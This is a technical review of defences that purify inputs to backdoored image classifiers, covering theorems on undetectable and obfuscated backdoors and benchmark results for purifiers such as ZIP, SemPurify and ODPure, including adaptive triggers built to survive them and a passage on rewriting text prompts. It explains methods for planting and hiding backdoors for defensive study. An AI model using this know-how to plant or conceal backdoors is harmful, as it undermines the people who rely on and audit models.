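Gaussian noise can limit the effect of a signature backdoor even though no efficient algorithm with only query access could establish that the backdoor exists. If a signature occupies the lowest bits of 512 colour values, adding it changes about half of those values by 1/255 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the trigger's Euclidean length is about 0.06. With noise of σ = 0.5, the total variation distance between the noisy clean and triggered photos is about 0.05, so the trigger can change the probability of any label by at most about 5 percentage points. Error-correcting codes would help the signature survive the noise, but they require a longer trigger.

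The theorems also concern a defender who has not yet seen a triggered input, but a purifier receives one whenever the attacker uses the backdoor. Changing almost any single bit of a validly signed photo invalidates the signature, and the model returns to its ordinary answer. A few queries close to the triggered photo could therefore expose the trigger, even though searching for it without the photo is infeasible.

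If a backdoor is undetectable, the defender can't inspect a model, declare it clean and stop purifying, so purification may reduce accuracy even for models that have no backdoor. The defender also can't find the real trigger and test the purifier on it, so assurance has to come from a proof about the noise, the masks or the task.

### When queries are no better than samples

Mitigating a suspect model has an advantage over training a new one because the mitigator can get the suspect model's label for any input it chooses. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) give two arguments that this advantage can disappear. Both assume the best case for the mitigator, in which the suspect model has no backdoor and labels every input correctly.

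The first argument uses a theorem that Feldman proved in 2009. It concerns a class of labelling rules with VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Suppose that an algorithm A learns this class from samples and queries, whatever the distribution of inputs. Then another algorithm can learn it to within an error of ε from samples alone. It needs roughly d/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and takes little more time than A. It works as follows:

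1. Draw that many labelled samples.
2. Treat them as the only inputs that exist, all equally likely, and run A on this miniature task.
3. Answer A's queries from the list of samples. Inputs that are not on the list never occur in the miniature task, so any fixed answer will do for them.
4. Return the rule that A finds. A works for every distribution, so its rule is accurate on the samples, and there are enough samples for the rule to be accurate on the real distribution too.

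The last step requires A to choose its rule from a limited class. Otherwise A could memorise the samples, and its rule would be perfect on the miniature task but useless elsewhere.

The theorem needs no cryptographic assumption, but A must work for every distribution because the miniature task may look nothing like the real one. If the defender knows the distribution, queries can help a great deal. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bit strings and the label indicates whether an unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from noisy random examples, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds it efficiently with queries. This is one reason the mitigators in the same paper assume uniformly distributed inputs.

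The second argument, Lemma 5.2, shows that knowing the distribution doesn't help if the labels have no structure. The inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings, and an independent coin flip decides each one's label. If a mitigator uses k samples and q queries, where k and q are each at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs, a learner without queries can match its accuracy with a number of samples proportional to k + q.

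The reason is that one input's label gives no information about another's, so the mitigator can do no better than store the labels it has seen, at most k + q, and guess the rest. A learner can fill a table of the same size from random samples. Some samples will be repeats, but 2(k + q) draws yield at least k + q different inputs on average.

For n = 20 there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. A mitigator with 1,000 samples and 99,000 queries can store up to 100,000 labels, and a learner needs about 105,000 samples to store as many. Both then have an error rate of about 45%. Even at the lemma's upper limits on k and q, the stored labels cover only half of the inputs and the error rate is about 25%. Neither approach therefore produces a useful model on the tasks the lemma describes.

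Both arguments apply to global mitigators, whose new model has to work without the old one, and neither directly limits a purifier that acts on single inputs. A purifier keeps the suspect model and can return its answer unchanged when the model has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether reading the suspect model's weights could make mitigation require fewer resources than learning.

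But patternless labels do defeat purifiers, for a different reason. Suppose the attacker flips the model's label for a single input x\*. Because the correct labels are coin flips, the altered model looks exactly like an honest model for another, equally likely task. So if a purifier, averaged over all tasks, gives the correct label of x\* with probability p when the model is honest, it does so with probability 1 − p when the label has been flipped. This is the two-point bound again, with two models in place of two images. Labelled samples would help only if they included x\*.

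### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study what a defender can do after receiving a particular input. They define a game for functions with two possible labels:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a given class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from that distribution.
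3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must give x\* the wrong label but disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw random inputs labeled by that function, but has no independent source of correct labels. The trigger is a complete input, so the game resembles an attack triggered by a secret list of ordinary photos. It doesn't cover photos with an added patch unless such photos already occur in the distribution.

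If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could swap the roles of f and f\* and no defence would work. The attacker must also commit to f before seeing x\*. Otherwise, for the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 elsewhere, the attacker could let f output 1 only at x\* and f\* output 1 only at some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would then see a function that outputs 1 at a random input, along with an unrelated input.

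With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − VC·ε, up to a constant factor in the second term, where VC is the VC dimension of the class. If VC·ε is large, the defender can do no better than guess. To achieve the best chance, the defender predicts the input's label from a modest number of random examples, without using the function's own answer for that input. The defender repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the function's answer.

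Each round needs enough examples for a good prediction but few enough to avoid the inputs the attacker corrupted. With a VC dimension of 100, ε = 0.000001 and 10,000 examples, the prediction is wrong at most 1% of the time, and the chance of drawing a corrupted example is also at most 1%.

This method can also repair the label, because the majority vote is a prediction of f(x\*). The defender needs typical inputs but not their correct labels, since the suspect model labels the examples. However, modern image classifiers have a VC dimension at least in the millions, so the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that affect an extremely small share of ordinary inputs. The method may also take far too long to run.

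Christiano and colleagues ask what a defender can do in polynomial time. They prove that every efficiently learnable class of functions is efficiently defendable, but that some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable. For decision trees whose inputs are uniformly random bits, defence is faster than learning and takes only as long as running the tree once.

The defender can test an input by counting the questions on its path through the tree. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 1% of random inputs have a path longer than 17 questions. Suppose x\* has a path of at most 17 questions in both f and f\*. Every input with the same answers to those questions gets the same two labels as x\*, so f and f\* disagree on all of these inputs, which make up at least one in 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) of all inputs. If ε is smaller than that fraction and the path in f has at most 17 questions,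 the path in f\* must be longer, so the defender can treat a long path as a warning sign.

For functions that arbitrary polynomial-size circuits can compute, efficient defence is impossible under cryptographic assumptions. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation and a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without its key. The key can be "punctured" at one input, so that it still gives every other output but reveals nothing about that one. The attack has four steps:

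1. Let f be an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function.
2. After learning x\*, write a program with the key punctured at x\* and the correct label of x\* stored separately. It computes the same function as f, so the two programs look alike after obfuscation.
3. Replace the stored label with the opposite one. The punctured key reveals nothing about the right label, so no efficient algorithm can notice the change.
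4. Use the obfuscated result as f\*. It differs from f only at x\*.

This result limits purifiers because anyone who could recover the correct label of the received input could compare it with the model's answer and win the game. So, under the same assumptions, no efficient purifier with only the information available in the game can give correct labels for every task in this class, even if it reads all the weights. But the hard tasks have labels that look random, so the theorem does not show that recognising churches is one of them.

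### When detecting and mitigating are equivalent

The step from recovering a label to raising an alarm also appears in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), which studies attacks on an honestly trained model. The attacker sees the model and submits a batch of inputs. A defence by detection must flag the batch whenever the model gets more than a small share of it wrong. A defence by mitigation returns its own answers and must flag the batch if too many of those are wrong. Both must rarely flag ordinary inputs.

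| | Secure mitigation | Defendability game | Detection and mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task? | Nature | Attacker | Chance, from a known family |
| Who supplies the model? | Attacker | Attacker | Honest trainer |
| Who picks the input? | Attacker | Chance | Attacker |
| What must the defender produce? | A canonical label | A verdict on the input | Right answers or a flag |

For classification, where each input has one right answer, a defence by detection provably exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does, with no cryptographic assumption needed. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender returns the model's own answers together with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares the mitigator's answers with the model's and flags the batch if they differ too often.

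If the model gets 80 inputs wrong in a batch of 1,000 and the mitigator gets at most 30 wrong, they disagree on at least 50. On ordinary batches, where each makes at most 20 errors, they disagree on at most 40. A threshold between 40 and 50 separates the two cases.

The comparison fails for generative tasks, because two good models can give different valid answers to the same prompt. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Their proof assumes three cryptographic tools: digital signatures that prevent an attacker from forging even a new signature on an already signed message, short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement, and encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

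The inputs in this task have difficulty levels, and a valid answer to an input of level k is another input of level at least k + √k, rounded down. A model trained on K samples can answer inputs up to about level K. The attacker feeds the model its own answers until one is too hard for the model to answer, and then encrypts that input. Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted too, so a detector cannot tell that this one is unusually hard. A mitigator can still answer it by drawing about √K fresh samples (about 100 when K = 10,000) and building a slightly stronger model. Detection remains impossible even if the detector uses far more samples than the trainer did.

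Neither result directly covers backdoors, because Gluch and Goldwasser assume an honest trainer. They note that the equivalence for classification may not hold when the trainer is the attacker. Their mitigator may also decline to answer, but the purifier in a self-driving car must return a label for the stop sign. An alarm that the model is wrong is enough to identify the right answer when there are two labels, but when there are 1,000 it rules out only one.

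The comparison itself also applies to purifiers. A purifier that always gave the correct label would reveal when a backdoor had changed a label, even if no efficient test of the model alone could find that backdoor.

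## What tests against fixed attacks show

No theorem covers most of the triggers and image classifiers that defenders face, so the evidence for purifiers such as ZIP comes from experiments. These experiments use fixed attacks, which the attacker does not adapt to the purifier. Even so, the results depend heavily on the trigger, the photos and the settings.

### The comparison of October 2026

Yu and colleagues compared their method, SemPurify, with five other purifiers. They used ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, and three data sets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign) and Imagenette (ImageNet photos from ten classes). For each data set they trained one classifier per attack and poisoned 5% of the training images.

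The tests covered five attacks. BadNet adds a small patch of random pixels. PhysicalBA also uses a patch, but trains the model on transformed copies so that the backdoor survives changes such as shifting and shrinking. Blended mixes random noise into the photo at a blend ratio of 0.2, and Semantic Blended mixes in a cartoon at a ratio of 0.1. WaNet warps the photo.

The other purifiers were ShrinkPad, BDMAE, ZIP, DataElixir and SampDetox. DataElixir uses a diffusion model to purify the images its detector flags. It can also clean training data, but Yu and colleagues ran it only on test images. SampDetox adds weak noise to the whole photo and strong noise to areas that seem to contain a visible trigger, then removes the noise. No purifier had access to the model's internals or to clean photos from the task.

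### How image tags guide the rebuilding

SemPurify first runs the received photo through the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), a network that describes photos with tags. RAM's encoder turns the photo into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture its visual features, and a second part of the network turns the embeddings into tags. SemPurify then blurs the photo and rebuilds it with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. The blurred photo guides the layout, the tags act as a text prompt, and the embeddings supply finer detail. Yu and colleagues took the parts that feed in this guidance from an existing image-restoration system and did not retrain them.

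When Yu and colleagues added a patch to the church photo, RAM produced two new tags, "daylight" and "lead to", but not "dog".

However, RAM processes the photo before the blur, so a trigger can affect the output even if the blur would erase it. For such triggers, SemPurify therefore lacks the perfect agreement that the theorem's version of ZIP has.

Yu and colleagues also tried each kind of guidance separately. Against the cartoon overlay on Imagenette, tags alone gave an ASR of 0.3% and a PA of 60%, while embeddings alone gave 7.0% and 73%. With both, ASR was 6.1% and PA was 78%. The embeddings evidently help restore the scene but probably also bring back some of the overlay.

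The table shows the averages over the five attacks, with ASR before PA in each cell.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 10% | 100% / 6% | 90% / 19% |
| ShrinkPad | 22% / 43% | 8% / 45% | 20% / 59% |
| BDMAE | 40% / 46% | 26% / 66% | 36% / 45% |
| ZIP | 3% / 72% | 7% / 75% | 7% / 79% |
| DataElixir | 1% / 69% | 14% / 34% | 34% / 56% |
| SampDetox | 1% / 74% | 5% / 47% | 29% / 59% |
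| SemPurify | 1% / 85% | 2% / 86% | 3% / 83% |

SemPurify had the highest average PA on every data set. It lowered clean accuracy by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 7 on GTSRB and 2 on Imagenette. It took about half a second per Imagenette photo, compared with 12 seconds for SampDetox and 15 for DataElixir. Its PA against WaNet on Imagenette is uncertain because the paper gives it as 82% in the main comparison and 77% in the test of tags and embeddings.

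### When a low ASR hides lost content

On CIFAR-10, SampDetox had a slightly lower average ASR than SemPurify, but its PA was about 11 points lower. PA can be much lower still, even when ASR is close to zero. For DataElixir on GTSRB with the BadNet patch, ASR was 2.49% and PA was 41.73%, so about 56% of the triggered signs received a wrong label other than the target.

The problem did not show up in clean accuracy either, which was 94.4%. That figure may come mostly from photos that DataElixir did not flag and so never purified.

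DataElixir can satisfy the agreement guarantee here only if δ is at least 0.53, because a bound of δ means PA can be at most δ below CA, and the gap is 53 percentage points. For SemPurify on the same task, CA was 93.4% and PA was 92.8%. Such a small gap is consistent with agreement but does not prove it, because gains on some photos can offset losses on others.

Earlier tests contain similar cases. When Shi and colleagues used a blur alone against PhysicalBA on CIFAR-10, ASR fell to 1.1%, but PA was only 41%.

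Similarity to the original photo can also be misleading. Against WaNet, BDMAE's outputs had an average structural similarity of 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means identical. But WaNet's warp still produced the target label 57% of the time on CIFAR-10, apparently because BDMAE had changed too little of each photo to remove it.

### Success on one trigger and failure on another

BDMAE reduced the attack success rate of the BadNet patch on CIFAR-10 to 0.7% but left the cartoon overlay's at 97.0%, as expected from a method that focuses on local triggers.

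Other failures are harder to predict. On Imagenette photos with blended noise, ASR was 96.66% after DataElixir and 97.71% after SampDetox, though both methods had brought it below 1% for the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10. DataElixir also brought ASR down to 1.3% on Imagenette when the trigger was the cartoon.

DataElixir's detector probably flagged few of the noisy photos, since clean accuracy was almost exactly the same as without a defence. An example image from Yu and colleagues still contains visible noise after SampDetox purifies it.

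The type of model also matters. Yu and colleagues tested BadCLIP, an attack with a nearly invisible trigger, on the image-text model CLIP. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects and animals, SemPurify reduced ASR from 98.3% to 0.2%, with a PA of 91.3%. On OxfordPets, a set of cat and dog breeds, it reduced ASR from 99.3% to 3.2%, with a PA of 93.3%. ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and adds a random border, did almost as well on Caltech101, with an ASR of 0.9% and a PA of 91.0%. Its ASR on OxfordPets was 47.9%, so testing only on Caltech101 would have made this simple method seem sufficient.

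### Three tests of ZIP

ZIP has been tested in three studies. Shi and colleagues published the original results in 2023, testing it against the BadNet, PhysicalBA and Blended attacks. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested it against seven attacks, and Yu and colleagues tested it in 2026. The table gives ZIP's ASR on ImageNet photos. The 2025 tests used 50 classes and the others used ten.

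| Attack | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 8% | 11% | 3% |
| PhysicalBA | 11% | 18% | 8% |
| Blended | 8% | 93% | 5% with noise, 16% with a cartoon |
| WaNet | – | 1% | 2% |
| Label-consistent | – | 77% | – |
| Adaptive-Patch | – | 95% | – |
| BATT | – | 99% | – |

The 2025 Blended attack used a Hello Kitty picture at a blend ratio of 0.1. A cartoon has large areas of even colour, which survive a blur better than random noise. This may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because ZIP did much better against a cartoon at the same ratio in 2026.

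BATT's trigger is a transformation of the whole photo, such as a rotation. A rotated photo contains no unnatural pattern for a diffusion model to remove. ShrinkPad and BDMAE left BATT's ASR at 100% on both data sets in the 2025 tests.

The label-consistent attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class, and alters them so that the model relies on the trigger to classify them. Chen, Shao and colleagues used the same patch for this attack as for BadNet. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after ZIP was 19% for BadNet and 90% for the label-consistent attack. How well ZIP works therefore depends on what the model has learned as well as on what the trigger looks like.

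ZIP's highest ASR in the 2026 comparison was 16%, and a defender who saw only that comparison would not learn of the failures in the 2025 tests. With 10,000 test photos, the sampling error in the ASR for each trigger is at most about one percentage point. But researchers did not draw the triggers at random from those that attackers might use, so the average over five attacks does not estimate the ASR of a sixth. The results support a conclusion about the listed attacks, models and settings. A failure can support a broader conclusion, because it disproves any guarantee that covers that trigger.

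The settings can reverse a result. Against PhysicalBA on GTSRB, ShrinkPad had an attack success rate of 100% in 2023 but 3% in 2026. Its clean accuracy was also much lower in 2026, at 44% rather than 97%, which suggests that the 2026 version changed the photos more.

The ASR figures from 2023 and 2026 also seem to use different definitions. In 2023, 5.7% of triggered GTSRB photos still got their clean label without a defence, presumably because that was also the target label. All the purified ASR figures for GTSRB that year were at least 5.5%, so they probably include those photos, whereas several 2026 figures are below 1%. PA is easier to compare. Over the three attacks both papers tested, ZIP's average PA was 72% in 2023 and 76% in 2026 on CIFAR-10, 91% and 82% on GTSRB, and 83% and 82% on Imagenette.

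### More blur, less accuracy

Shi and colleagues varied the blur in ZIP to see how strong it should be. The table shows their results for Imagenette, in the order CA, ASR and PA.

| Block size | BadNet | Blended | PhysicalBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 84% / 8% / 84% | 84% / 26% / 63% | 90% / 23% / 80% |
| 4 by 4 | 83% / 7% / 82% | 81% / 8% / 78% | 87% / 11% / 87% |
| 8 by 8 | 72% / 13% / 73% | 71% / 8% / 67% | 77% / 19% / 76% |

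Going from 2-by-2 to 4-by-4 blocks lowered clean accuracy by up to 3 points and greatly reduced the ASR of Blended and PhysicalBA. Going to 8-by-8 blocks lowered clean accuracy by about another 10 points with almost no benefit, and ASR went back up for BadNet and PhysicalBA. One possible reason is that the classifier makes more mistakes on badly restored photos, and some of those mistakes happen to be the target label. Counting how often purified clean photos get the target label would help separate such mistakes from the effect of the trigger.

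Shi and colleagues' main Imagenette results match those for the 2-by-2 blur on BadNet and the 4-by-4 blur on the other attacks. A zero-shot defender can't choose the blur to suit the attack, but that matters little here, because the 4-by-4 blur works about as well against BadNet as the 2-by-2 blur does.

Greyscale conversion was a poor substitute because it reduced the clean accuracy of the model with the Blended backdoor to 80% and left the attack's success rate at 99%.

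### A theorem about the conflict

Chen, Shao and colleagues found a similar conflict when they increased the padding in ShrinkPad and the share of the image that BDMAE masks. On CIFAR-10, stronger settings lowered both the ASR of the BadNet patch and clean accuracy. They proposed a theorem to explain why:

average of ‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

F(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to its K labels, and x̃ is the purified version of x. The distributions μ and μ̃ describe the model's internal scores before and after purification. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, is the smallest average distance the scores in one distribution would have to move to produce the other. α is the largest ratio of a purified image's probability density given x to its density over all inputs.

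Chen, Shao and colleagues interpret this to mean that a purifier that barely changes the scores cannot change the predictions for triggered photos much, so the backdoor keeps working. In their view, changing the scores more could stop the backdoor but risks lowering clean accuracy.

The theorem does not establish this because it gives only an upper limit. A large change in the scores does not necessarily stop the backdoor or reduce clean accuracy. Chen, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee the model's performance on clean photos.

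Another problem is that α can be very large. Suppose a purifier has no randomness and turns 10,000 equally likely photos into 10,000 different images. Then α is 10,000, and with ten labels the right-hand side is about 63,000 times W₁. The left-hand side can never exceed 1.42, so the limit is useless unless W₁ is tiny. If images can vary continuously, α is infinite.

The inequality can also be false. Suppose half of all photos show churches and half show dogs, and the purifier replaces each photo with a random one from the same mixture. The new photo does not depend on the old one, so α is 1. The distribution of scores stays the same, so W₁ is 0. The theorem therefore implies that no prediction changes, but a model that recognises both subjects changes its answer half the time. The proof wrongly treats the labels whose probabilities change most as the same for every pair of photos.

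The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, never increases the distance between two lists of scores. A purifier therefore has to change the scores for a triggered photo to change the model's answer, but it need not change the scores for clean photos, so the conflict is not inevitable. The measurements show that it is common in existing methods, though ZIP's results with 2-by-2 and 4-by-4 blocks show that the effect on clean photos can be small.

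REFINE, the defence that Chen, Shao and colleagues built on this analysis, tries to avoid the conflict by shuffling the meanings of the labels, so that the model's output "truck" might stand for "church". A trained network transforms each photo of a church into an image that the model labels "truck", and the defence translates that label back to "church". REFINE kept ASR below 3% in all the main tests, including those with BATT. It isn't zero-shot, because the network needs unlabelled photos from the task. Clean accuracy was 91% with all the CIFAR-10 photos and 84% with a fifth of them.

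The ASR can be low even when triggered photos get the wrong label. If a trigger survives the transformation and the model outputs "dog", the shuffle turns that answer into something else, such as "ship", which is still wrong but counts as a failed attack. Chen, Shao and colleagues report CA and ASR but not PA, so it is unclear how many triggered photos got the right label.

### A trigger made by a diffusion model

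*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to make the trigger. The attack targets people who add generated images to a small training set. Partway through generating an image, the attacker slightly rescales and shifts the model's internal representation of it. The remaining steps turn this change into natural-looking detail. The attacker poisons only images of the target class and leaves their labels correct.

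In one test, 20 people tried to find the poisoned image among five. They chose wrongly 80% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

Purification with DataElixir lowered ASR from 98% to 78% on a small version of CIFAR-10, from 72% to 51% on ten ImageNet classes and from 98% to 82% on photos of celebrities. Xiang and colleagues classify DataElixir as a defence for training data, so it appears to have been applied to the generated training images, not to test inputs. The result suggests that a classifier can still learn this trigger from purified images. Unlike the other tests, it does not measure how well a purifier would protect an already backdoored model from triggered photos.

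### Rewriting text prompts

For language models, the nearest equivalent of purification is to rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) explains that defences based on paraphrasing assume rewording removes the trigger and keeps the meaning. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), translating test inputs into French and back reduced ASR from 100% to 42% on one task and 23% on another. Accuracy fell from 95% to 86% and from 84% to 79%. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) uses a language model with a fixed instruction to rephrase each query without its harmful content. A guarantee like the one for Gaussian noise would require a limit on the total variation distance between the rewritten clean and triggered prompts. That distance has no simple formula when a language model does the rewriting, and a faithful rewrite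 may keep the trigger if the trigger is part of the meaning. Certificates exist for restricted changes, such as the word substitutions in work that *MaskPure* (2024) cites, but they do not cover free rewriting. *BadActs* (2024) found that removing suspicious words lowers clean accuracy and works poorly against triggers that are not specific words, such as a writing style.

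## Attackers who know the purifier

An adaptive attacker knows which purifier the defender uses and designs the backdoor to work despite it. If purified triggered photos differ recognisably from purified clean ones, the attacker can train the model to respond to that difference, even if purification changes the trigger.

Few researchers have tested purifiers against attackers who know the purifier, and their tests cover only part of what such an attacker could do. Even so, the attack success rate rose to between 60% and 80% for two purifiers that had kept it below 10% against fixed attacks.

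### The purifier and the model as one system

The user receives the label f(g(x)), so the attacker targets the purifier g and the model f together. The attacker chooses the trigger, which determines what triggered photos look like after purification. The attacker also influences what the model responds to, through training examples if they can only poison data, or directly if they supply the model.

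Total variation distance measures how much the attacker can gain. Let P be the distribution of purified clean photos and Q the distribution of purified triggered photos, taking into account both the choice of photo and the purifier's randomness. There is a set of images A for which Q(A) − P(A) = TV(P, Q). If the model answers "dog" for every image in A and works normally otherwise, then

ASR ≥ Q(A)

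loss of clean accuracy ≤ P(A)

With Q(A) = 0.70 and P(A) = 0.10, for example, the attack works at least 70% of the time and lowers clean accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. But for any model, ASR can exceed the rate at which the model gives purified clean photos the target label by at most TV(P, Q).

A difference that survives purification helps the attacker only if it is large compared with the ordinary variation between photos. Suppose a trigger makes purified photos 0.05 brighter, while the average brightness of ordinary purified photos follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a model that checks only brightness, the distance between the distributions with and without the trigger is only 0.10. If the trigger instead adds 0.05 to a pattern whose strength has a standard deviation of only 0.01 among ordinary photos, the distance is 0.99. The four-pixel model that answered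 "dog" whenever two pixels averaged above 0.5 could not reliably distinguish its trigger from ordinary brightness in practice, because many ordinary photos are that bright.

Some guarantees hold even against an attacker who knows the purifier. Gaussian noise limits the effect of a short trigger on every model, and the theorem's version of ZIP gives perfect agreement for patterns that the blur erases. For other triggers, ZIP's corollary shows that the blurred trigger A†Ap remains in the purified image, where a model can learn to recognise it.

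### An attacker who trains on ZIP's output

Shi and colleagues tested this. They added a trigger to 5% of the training photos, purified those photos with the blur-and-greyscale version of ZIP and gave them the target label. They then trained a new classifier on these photos and the unpurified rest of the training set. At test time they used the original trigger. They do not name the data set. The table gives CA, ASR and PA, in that order.

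| Purifier at test time | BadNet | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% / 24% / 76% | 85% / 22% / 48% |
| ShrinkPad | 69% / 10% / 70% | 75% / 12% / 47% |
| Blur without rebuilding | 81% / 31% / 71% | 78% / 64% / 37% |
| ZIP with blur and greyscale | 58% / 80% / 28% | 76% / 75% / 33% |
| ZIP with blur | 82% / 18% / 77% | 82% / 29% / 51% |
| ZIP with greyscale | 63% / 74% / 33% | 74% / 41% / 36% |

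When the attacker had prepared for the purifier, the attack success rate (ASR) after purification was 79.89% for BadNet and 75.21% for Blended. The same purifier had reduced ASR to 5.53% and 7.75% for the ordinary versions of these attacks on CIFAR-10.

Without the purifier, the trigger worked on less than a quarter of photos, so ZIP more than tripled its success rate. A defender who tested this model without ZIP would have underestimated the danger.

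The results only partly support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that switching to blur alone or greyscale alone can "effectively" mitigate the attacks. Blur alone reduced BadNet's ASR to 18.47%, slightly below the rate without a purifier, but greyscale alone left it at 73.52%. Blended's ASR was 28.83% with blur and 40.71% with greyscale, both higher than the 21.83% without a purifier.

For BadNet, clean accuracy fell by 24 percentage points with the matching purifier and by 19 with greyscale, but did not fall with blur. This is probably because every purified photo in the training set had the target label, so the model learned to associate that label with side effects of the greyscale version, such as weaker colours.

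Those side effects can't explain the whole result. With a CA of 58%, the model mislabels 42% of purified clean photos. If all ten classes are equally common, as in CIFAR-10, another 10% of photos belong to the target class. Even if the model gave both groups the target label, that would be only 52% of photos, so the remains of the patch must account for at least 28 points of the 80% ASR. The same calculation gives at least 41 points for Blended.

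The attacker in this test was also fairly limited. It used standard triggers, chosen without regard to ZIP, and controlled only 5% of the training data. A supplier who chose the trigger to survive the purifier and controlled all of training could probably do better.

### Secret and random purifiers

Shi and colleagues point out that an attacker may not know which transformation the defender uses, and they recommend using several. But this secrecy is hard to rely on, because ZIP's code is public and both ZIP and SemPurify use publicly available models. An attacker can run close copies of both purifiers and has to guess only the settings and the random numbers.

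The guess doesn't have to be exact either. The BadNet attack prepared for blur and greyscale together worked almost as well against greyscale alone.

If the defender picks one of the three versions of ZIP at random for each photo, the results above average to an ASR of 57% for BadNet and 48% for Blended. If the attacker can submit a BadNet photo four times and the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. Always using blur would work better against these two attacks, but the attacker could then prepare for blur. Shi and colleagues did not test an attacker who does this. An attacker who knows the full list of transformations could also prepare for all of them.

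Adding more transformations does not necessarily help. If the purifier uses transformation i with probability wᵢ, and TVᵢ is the distance between purified clean and triggered photos under that transformation, then

TV of the random purifier ≤ w₁·TV₁ + w₂·TV₂ + … + wₖ·TVₖ

The two sides are equal when the transformation can be identified from the purified image, as it might be if the image is grey. Choosing a transformation at random then does no better than the average transformation.

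This also indicates how much randomness a defender needs. Suppose each transformation either erases the trigger or leaves it easy to recognise, and the defender wants to limit the attacker's gain to 5 percentage points. If the output reveals which transformation was used, at least 95% of the random choices must erase the trigger. A thousand transformations that all leave the trigger recognisable give no protection. Gaussian noise can make clean and triggered photos harder to tell apart without erasing the trigger, but limiting the gain to 5 points for a single photo requires a standard deviation of about eight times the trigger's length.

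Random settings don't always make a purifier harder to attack, as ShrinkPad shows. It can shrink a 32-by-32 photo to 28 by 28 and add a random border, which leaves the photo in any of 25 positions. The attacker can't predict where the patch will be, but the model can learn to recognise it anywhere, as it does in PhysicalBA. In tests by Shi and colleagues, PhysicalBA's ASR after ShrinkPad was 90.5% on CIFAR-10, and on Imagenette ShrinkPad raised the ASR from 73% to 97%. PhysicalBA is therefore an adaptive attack on ShrinkPad, but a fixed attack when researchers use it to test ZIP or SemPurify.

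### Triggers chosen to survive ODPure

ODPure, the September 2026 purifier for object detectors, makes 45 damaged copies of each photo by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at three strengths each. A diffusion-based model restores every copy, and the detector processes them all. ODPure then groups similar boxes that have the same label, discards those without enough support from other boxes, and keeps the box with the highest confidence score in each group. The method assumes that real objects reappear consistently across the copies but that a trigger survives only some kinds of damage.

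This worked well against a chessboard trigger that made a YOLO detector label other objects "person". On COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, the attack success rate fell from 94.6% to 1.5%.

*ODPure* also reports tests with two triggers chosen to defeat the purifier. One was a plain white square, which has no fine texture for the damage to destroy. The other was a Poké Ball from the Pokémon games, which the restoration model might treat as a real object and rebuild. In the same setting, the ASR after purification was 62.3% for the white square and 31.1% for the Poké Ball.

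The tests covered two detectors, two data sets and three goals for the attacker: a wrong label, a missing object or an object that isn't there. Across these twelve combinations, the attack success rate after purification was 0% to 28% for the chessboard, 7% to 46% for the Poké Ball and 24% to 73% for the white square. Size doesn't explain the white square's advantage, since it measured 15 by 15 pixels while the chessboard measured 29 by 29 in the wrong-label and missing-object attacks.

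*ODPure* reports in its main text that purification reduced ASR for the white square by over 60%, but the largest reduction in any combination in the supplement's detailed results was 48 percentage points, or 56% of the original rate.

Under the voting rule, a group needs about ten boxes that agree, so a false detection could pass if the trigger survived in about a quarter of the 45 copies. ODPure also groups boxes separately for each label, so it can report the same car as both "car" and "person". This may be why the detector regained much of its accuracy while the attack still worked. Its mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects, rose from 4.5% to 44.6%, compared with 53.4% on clean photos.

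In these tests the attacker changed only the trigger, and the detector learned from ordinary triggered photos. An attacker who also trained the detector on restored photos might achieve an ASR above 62.3%.

### Attempts to defeat Februus

Doan and colleagues considered an attacker with full control of the classifier's training. Their purifier, Februus, uses a GradCAM heat map to find the trigger, removes that region of the image, and fills in the gap. The attacker can therefore try to keep the trigger out of the heat map or make the gap too hard to fill.

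One attack tried to hide the trigger by penalising the classifier during training whenever the heat map highlighted anything in a triggered photo. A weak penalty had little effect, and Februus still removed the trigger. A strong penalty lowered both clean accuracy and ASR, and the classifier's average confidence fell below 20%, which could alert a defender. Training the heat map to point away from the trigger or to look random produced similar trends. At test time, changes to the whole photo that were large enough to mislead the heat map also made the classifier ignore the trigger.

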